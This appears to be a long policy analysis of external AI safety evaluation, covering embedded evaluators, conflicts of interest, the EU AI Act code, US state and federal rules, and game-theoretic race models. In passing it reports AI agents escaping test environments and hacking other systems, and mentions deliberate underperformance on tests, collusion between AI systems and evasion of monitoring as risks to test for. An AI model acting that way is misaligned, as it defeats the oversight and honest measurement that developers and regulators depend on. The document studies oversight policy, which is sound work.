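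The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted each company to use several evaluators, let them publish how their conclusions differ, and give them the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff. They also wanted evaluators to speak directly to the board, keep their funding even if their findings are embarrassing, and have no other significant business with frontier AI companies.

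Accenture seems to fail this last condition, because it also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. When NPR asked both companies about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that don't mention it. Anthropic is also paying for the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that the work is urgent and that, in the long term, the money should come from "pooled or government sources". That is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay at first, but Accenture's first reports will need outside confirmation more than METR's or AISI's would.

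On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). They can see some of OpenAI's internal resources, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that their access was nothing like an employee's.

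The terms support that judgment. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR's first project covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), though METR had wanted a broader survey. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that nobody gets access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

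OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Publication terms have already improved somewhat. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

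Formal access may not help much if employees are afraid to talk, because an evaluator can't easily tell when they are leaving something out. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

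### Who can put pressure on an evaluator

Companies can influence an evaluator without paying it. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power. It acknowledged that these benefits give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with developers. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

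The most detailed criticism of AEF-1 comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent ties as well, and *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

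- One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.
- A researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. The checklist in that report doesn't show the earlier job.
- A former consultant to OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

None of this proves that anybody changed a finding. In the first case, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so the evaluators had been more open than the checklist required. It is also hard to find skilled testers who have never worked for a leading developer. But a rule like the one at *PNAS* only requires people to disclose recent ties and doesn't bar them from the work. Following it would take evaluators almost no effort, so Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 should include one. It would also be reasonable to take staff off an assessment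 if they are negotiating a job with the company they are assessing.

Having several developers creates another gap. AEF-1 requires that the company under test not control the evaluator, but it doesn't explicitly bar control by a competitor, which might gain from a harsh verdict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the assessment go ahead. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The open letter's wording is better on this point, because its signatories oppose ownership or governance of evaluators by any frontier AI company.

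Control over future access may be a company's strongest influence on an evaluator. An evaluator who depends on the company's invitation might soften a report to secure the next one, and no disclosure form can reveal that. The best evidence against this fear is METR's record. It publicly rejected part of Anthropic's risk argument in May, and Anthropic still gave it the August report to review. But METR is well known, and a company that shut it out would attract attention. A smaller group might take a greater risk by publishing similar criticism.

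A developer's power to withdraw access matters less to a tester that also works with other developers. A tester that works equally with five companies loses only a fifth of its access if one drops it. If one developer were far ahead, every evaluator interested in the most advanced models would depend on that company. But if there are many developers and many evaluators, a company can look for a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent this.

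### Relying on a few testers

The same few organisations do much of this work. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report and a review of OpenAI's monitoring system. It was also about to start its embedded work at OpenAI, and in September it was discussing similar work at Anthropic. If METR is wrong about how models evade monitoring, both companies could rely on the same mistake, and so could anyone comparing them.

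In biology, SecureBio is in a similar position. Its virology test appears in more than one developer's reports, and SecureBio is adapting it for the European Commission as part of a group led by the non-profit FAR.AI. A blind spot in the test could mislead the developer, the outside evaluator and the regulator at once. SecureBio withholds some questions to check whether models have learned the ones it shares. This guards against leaks, but not against a threat that its experts haven't thought of.

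Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, as CNA notes, and an evaluator that has worked inside several companies knows things each would like to keep from the others. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers and made them use its own devices, which never left the building. Such precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder for an evaluator to recognise a problem at one company that it has already seen at another.

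The limits are tighter between rival countries. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has a working group with SecureBio and Beijing-based Concordia AI on making biology evaluations comparable (NTI, 2026). The group uses only lawfully public information and general discussion. It could help Chinese and American testers describe their methods in the same way, but it can't verify what companies in either country have internally.

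Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against a handful of organisations controlling oversight. The open letter's solution is to give each company several evaluators, each with expertise in a different area. It would be safer still if two evaluators sometimes covered the same area without seeing each other's work, because specialists who each examine something different can't catch one another's mistakes.

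### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to companies, and pay for the audits from fees contributed by participating companies. A company could then no longer reward a friendly auditor with more work or drop a critical one, and new auditing firms would have steady funding.

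Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also think that someone other than the audited company must fund audits at AAL-3 and above. A plan in Tech Policy Press uses Germany's TÜV associations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model and recommends that governments create similar institutions before the first disaster.

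The clearinghouse would weaken a company's two strongest means of influencing its auditors, payment and future access. It would do less about jobs, since an auditor might still hope to work for the company one day. It also wouldn't guarantee auditors more than four days or the right to read internal messages unless its standards covered access as well as auditors' qualifications. A federal body brings political risk too. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed agencies to more partisan influence, which is one reason it leaves the audits to private firms.

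The fee scheme's biggest weakness is that it is voluntary. Developers with good safety records would have the most to gain from joining, and the one that most needed an audit could stay out. If a single company led the field and refused to join, the clearinghouse would have little of importance to audit. If several companies were near the lead, those that joined could at least advertise their membership, and customers or insurers might start to ask the others why they hadn't joined.

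## How laws and public bodies attach consequences to test results

The law can bind a developer that stays out of a voluntary clearinghouse, if the developer wants to sell in that market. Several governments now have laws or schemes that rely on test results. These differ in who has to test, how good the tests must be, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result. None sets a public capability threshold at which every developer has to strengthen its protections.

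### The EU's law and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the laws in force. It places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

Most of the detail about testing under the EU AI Act is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and its safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Companies that don't sign the Code still have to obey the Act, so Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, has to show that it complies in some other way.

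The safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. They run lighter tests during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the EU market. The tests cover propensities as well as capabilities, and the propensities to consider include colluding with other AI systems.

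Appendix 3 of the Code sets the standard for these tests, which must have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Testers can show this with large enough samples, for example, or by keeping test questions out of the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

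Testers also have to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could, and reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, the same figure as AEF-1.

Two companies could meet this standard with different tests. They could also draw different conclusions from the same score, because each signatory defines its own "risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model can do. A company that finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and reassess the risk.

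The Code's definitions limit that freedom somewhat. "Best practice" means whatever providers of such models accept as the best method, so a careless industry could set a low standard. But the Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company therefore can't always defend a weak test by pointing out that its rivals use it too.

The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. By the time a model goes on the market, the office should have a report with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late, when customers may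 already be using the model. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, but the Commission can act afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

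### When a company can skip the outside test

Under the Code, a company normally has to bring in independent evaluators as well as testing the model itself. The rule has two exceptions, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also summarizes. A company doesn't need an outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't get one. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

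The Code gives a public call for evaluators, open for 20 business days, as an example of an early search. This exception could become important if many developers release models at about the same time, since the few qualified evaluators can't assess them all at once.

The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than those in most private agreements between evaluators and developers.

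To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, a company compares its new model with a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The exception does not apply if the company foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or knows of a difference that would materially increase the risk.

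The exception saves effort on models that add little danger, and it works much like the comparison with an older model that the Frontier Model Forum suggests as a first step. But it could let risk build up gradually. A company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, and outsiders don't need to have evaluated the reference model. If five models in a row were each 3% more capable than the one before, the last would be 16% more capable than the original reference model, and outsiders might not have evaluated any of them. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare every model in such a series with the first.

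Companies will rarely be able to use a rival's model as the reference, because they would need all the information required for a full assessment of that model, including its weights. Ten companies with nearly identical closed models would therefore each have to assess their own. This duplicates work but makes it more likely that someone notices a danger.

The Code doesn't require a company to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would have little to gain. It also means that one developer can end every developer's duty to protect weaker models against theft by publishing the weights of a strong one.

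### California and New York: penalties for broken promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of any part outside evaluators played in it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score, or require outside evaluators.

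The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements about the risks of its models, or doesn't follow its own framework. Suppose companies A and B get the same alarming result on a biology test. A has promised to delay any model that scores this high, while B has promised only to describe the result in its next report. If both release their models immediately, only A has broken the law.

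The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its policy, which removed a promise that California could have enforced. The fines are too small to have much effect by themselves, since a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more.

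The best defence of SB 53 is that it is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and lets public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers know too little to write good rules now, but they could act too late if they wait until they know more. Published frameworks at least let them see which promises companies keep. Ziosi also says that SB 53 should not be the last step, and that California will need stronger evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents.

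The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version drops the ban and follows California's approach, which holds developers mainly to frameworks they write themselves. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and they face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to California's SB 53.

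Federal law could still displace these rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that a bipartisan draft from June would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws.

### A secret federal test that developers can decline

The US government's testing scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners that get early access.

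The executive order's 30-day review period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. Under this order, the government could have tested Mythos Preview before the companies in Project Glasswing received it. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* instead describes the period as a review before public release, and reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

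The order comes closer than any of the laws to a common threshold, because one agency applies one standard to every model it reviews. The 30-day limit is also reasonable. It allows about 21 business days, roughly what the EU's Code recommends. If six developers each submitted four models a year and every review took the full 30 days, the agency would have an average of two models under review at any time.

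But developers don't have to take part, and the order requires nothing of a developer whose model crosses the threshold. It explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It also covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology could go unexamined.

Secrecy makes the scheme hard to judge. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others urged the president to publish the voluntary framework, in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money, do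 the assessments, while the agencies still make the final decision. This would keep the test questions secret while letting someone other than the NSA look for faults in the test.

The government has more power over developers than the order suggests. The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came ten days after the order. The commerce secretary's letter ending the controls, quoted in the Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for releasing future models too. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that OpenAI didn't want this to become the normal process, and wrote that the dispute with Anthropic highlighted the lack of a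 consistent framework.

A company that expects an export ban if it refuses isn't entirely free to refuse. Such pressure can work quickly, but the company can't know in advance which test result will trigger it, and its rivals can't tell whether the same result would lead to the same treatment.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the administration announced a second voluntary scheme. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee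 make sure that problems get fixed.

The accord covers both capability and propensity, including whether models hack systems without being asked to. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and there is no penalty for a company that ignores the findings. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this light approach as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

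On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

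The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anybody can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but they don't make the auditors' findings comparable. A company that hired METR for a year and one that hired a consulting firm for six weeks would both have met the December deadline. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and that work could be more valuable than the audits.

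### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going much further. As of 4 December, they had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

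*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, as a bipartisan plan to require frontier developers to include outside evaluators in their development work. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

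All three would add what Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside testing lacks. She told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone can't change how companies behave, and that they also need measurement standards, a way to report failures to the people affected, clear responsibilities, and a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find.

The proposals differ in what would happen when a model fails a test. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay unreleased unless the regulator approved it, so a delay by the regulator would also delay the release. If the regulator had to step in to block a release, the company could go ahead while the regulator was still deciding. A company facing strong competition would fight hard to avoid the first kind of rule, though it would know that its rivals had to wait too.

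Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If Chinese developers stayed about seven months behind American ones, they would pass today's best American models nearly a year before those measures took effect.

### A FINRA for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body that could work faster than a government agency. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

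The body would use a set of benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open or closed. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, replace saturated ones, and eventually write its own secret tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

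This scheme would make results more comparable than any of the others, because the same organisation would run the same tests on every developer's models. One weakness is that the benchmark scores that define a "frontier" model would rise as the best models improve. A model released seven months behind the leader might be as good at hacking as the model that caused alarm seven months earlier, yet fall below the new cut-off and go untested. The cut-off should therefore rise only for abilities that have stopped being dangerous, for instance because defenders have caught up.

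Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a stricter system, in which a federal agency could block a model's release from the first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration.

FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) backs its authority. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency explicitly authorized to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies. Bloomberg had reported that the SEC would oversee the AI body too, though securities regulators have no obvious expertise in biological weapons.

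The version the companies are now planning has no such backing. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies haven't decided what it could do to a member that broke those standards.

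Meta may not join the proposed standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Chinese developers have even less reason to take part. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives foreign companies to join, and a body without legal powers can't withhold that access. Competitors that jointly decide to delay their models could also face antitrust problems.

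### Four routes to a common rule

| Route | Who it covers | How quickly it can change | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer above a set size that does business in the territory | Slowly, though regulators can adjust some details | Reports and fines; in the EU, withdrawal from the market |
| Code of practice | Companies that sign; the rest must comply with the law in some other way | The EU's took nine months to draft, and its lead authors suggest a review about every two years | Nothing alone, but a regulator can enforce the law behind it |
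| Industry body | Its members, or everyone in the market if a law requires membership | Quarterly, in Hassabis's plan | Little without a law; with one, it could keep a model off the market |
| Voluntary pledge | Whoever signs | Whenever the signatories agree | Nothing |

Statutes cover the most developers and have the most force, but their numerical thresholds go out of date. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the EU's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it. An industry body could revise its tests every few months, which matters when a new model can solve the hardest test the first time anyone runs it.

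A law could combine these strengths by requiring every developer to pass a common test and leaving its details to a technical body. The EU has come closest, with a binding law and a more flexible code, but it lets each company set its own threshold. The American order sets a single threshold for hacking but doesn't require developers to be tested. Both could get a common rule by building on what they have. The EU could adopt a common threshold, and Congress could make the federal test compulsory.

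A technical body would need enough expert staff to keep up. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and cited Britain's AISI as an example of how to recruit them. AISI has no enforcement powers, but it pays far more than government usually does and has hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### If one developer were far ahead

If one company were two years ahead of everyone else, the voluntary schemes would lose most of their force. The standards body would depend on that company for the only frontier models, and perhaps for most of its money. A coordinated slowdown would have no other companies to include. The company could also leave the White House accord without worrying about losing customers to a rival that had stayed in.

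SB 53 would still apply, and the summaries of internal use it requires would be especially valuable if the leading developer did not release its best models. But the company could weaken the commitments in its framework, or break them and pay a fine that would barely affect its finances.

The EU's rules would work better. A leader's new model would be more capable than any reference model, so the leader could not avoid outside evaluation on the grounds that the model was "similarly safe". Large fines and the threat of exclusion from the European market would also still give it a reason to comply. But the leader would largely set any standard based on what providers accept as best practice. It could also avoid the full pre-release assessment by never putting the model on the European market. According to The Next Web, some lawyers already argue that a research exemption puts companies' internal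 testing outside the Act.

If the leading AI developer were American, the US government would have the most direct power over it. The government has already shown that an export order can take a company's best model offline, and an agency can test a model for one dangerous ability without comparing it to another company's. But export controls are a poor substitute for a rule about test results, because they restrict who can access a model without requiring the company to make it safer.

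Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, doesn't help with a model its developer never releases. Of the current proposals, the SAFE AI Act is the best suited to a single leading developer, because government evaluators would work inside the company and the government could limit how fast the company's AI capabilities grew. So far the bill has one Republican backer.

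## How competition weakens common evaluations

Most current rules give developers some choice about how thoroughly they test a model. Thorough testing takes weeks, and a rival can use those weeks to release first. Game theory can describe this problem because each company's gain depends on what the other does.

### Two developers and one test

Suppose two developers, A and B, have similar models nearly ready. Each can test its model fully or cut testing short and release sooner. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

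| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A cuts testing short | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gains a point by cutting its testing short, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests fully, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both cut their testing short and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

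A penalty can make full testing the better choice. Suppose a company that cuts its testing short loses 2 points if caught, which happens with probability q. Its expected loss is 2q and its gain from cutting short is always 1, so full testing is better when q exceeds one half. At q = 0.6, for example, the only company to cut its testing short can expect 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 points, less than the 3 it would get by testing fully. If auditors caught only 30% of short tests, the penalty would have to be more than 3.3 points. A penalty smaller than the gain never works, even if detection is certain, so a $1 million fine won't deter a company that expects to earn more than that from an early release.

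Common evaluations help mainly by making it easier for outsiders to detect inadequate testing. A company that has to report its token budget, number of attempts and testing time can't easily pass off a short test as a full one. If every company used its own private tests, outsiders might never know that a test had been cut short.

The game leaves out, among other things, that frontier developers release models every few months and can respond to how a rival behaved last time. Suppose each company tests fully until it catches the other cutting its tests short, and never tests fully again after that. Testing fully every time is then worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of the next release relative to the current one. Cheating is worth 4 now and 2 for each later release, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Full testing is at least as good if δ is 0.5 or more. If the cheating goes unnoticed for one extra release,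 δ has to be at least 0.71, so slow detection makes cooperation harder.

Cooperation also breaks down if a company thinks its current model could decide the race, because the company then has little reason to care about later releases. Cooperation is harder with ten developers than with two, since nine careful companies can punish a careless one only by becoming careless themselves.

Reputation and liability work much like the penalty. If short testing adds a 1% chance of an accident that would lose the company 100 points through lawsuits and departing customers, the expected loss is 1 point, which cancels the gain. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so liability is a weak deterrent against the worst accidents. The payoffs cover only the two companies. Short testing leaves each of them a point worse off in the end, but it could harm the public far more, or not at all if the skipped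 tests were useless.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit today's industry. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". B, for example, might prefer a fast race to a careful one, and get 3 points if both developers cut testing short but only 2 if both test fully. B would then refuse an agreement even if somebody could enforce it. It would also gain 2 points rather than 1 by cutting testing short, so the penalty would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. A developer like this won't adopt a voluntary standard, so a government would have to impose the rule over its objections.

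### What race models say about information

The testing game assumes two evenly matched companies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how a race changes when competitors know more about each other's strength. In its model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

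If μ is 2 and e is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability can make a team more or less careful. In the two-team case, a team that knows only its own capability takes a share of the possible precautions equal to half that number, so a team at 1.8 takes 90%. If it also knows that its rival is at 1.6, the share equals its lead and falls to 20%. A team at 1.0 that learns its rival is at 0.1 raises its precautions from 50% to 90%. With these settings, knowing the rival's capability does more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones.

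Less enmity always makes the race safer, and it can reverse the result about information. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's.

The team with the best score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, in which a state with a performance lead of d wins with probability

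1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is close to zero, developers have nearly equal chances of winning whatever the lead, and when m is very large, even the smallest lead determines the winner. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting precautions then increases a developer's chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities does harm. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability only if m, the decisiveness parameter, is above about 6. At that level, a state that took no precautions would beat an equally capable state that took every precaution 99.8% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because a state that learns it is far ahead or far behind has less reason to take risks.

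Their historical cases illustrate both effects, though they don't test the model. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, led American officials to speed up because it showed them that a close rival was slightly ahead.

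In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. That doesn't describe the AI industry well, because the company in second place releases AI systems too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides became less careful, since each got only part of the benefit of its own care. If neither side knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and both sides' precautions count equally, each side takes up to 45% fewer precautions than in the basic version.

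### Whether published scores could feed a race

Dangerous-capability evaluations reveal how strong a company's models are, so publishing the results could in principle make a race worse. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is most harmful in close races, and the leading companies' best models were nearly level in Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. A high hacking score also serves as advertising, and a company that wants to rank well has a reason to train on published tests.

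But rivals already know most of this. Once a company has released a model, anybody can buy access and test it, and general benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. Dangerous-capability scores reveal much more about models that are still secret than about released ones. So far, the AI market also doesn't look winner-take-all enough for public knowledge to be the greater danger. Several companies with nearly equal models all have paying customers, so a company can fall a few weeks behind without losing everything. That could change if one company's model became good enough at AI research for the company to pull away from the rest.

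The two race models also concern knowledge of capabilities, but a company can learn from evaluations whether its rivals tested their models properly and which protections they used. In the testing game, that knowledge raises the chance that incomplete testing is detected, which makes full testing more attractive. It would be sensible for companies to publish how they test and protect their models, and to share the scores of unreleased models confidentially with a government body or outside evaluator until release. If companies keep everything secret, they may overestimate each other, as the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet Union.

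### What companies have written about their rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a provision that the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

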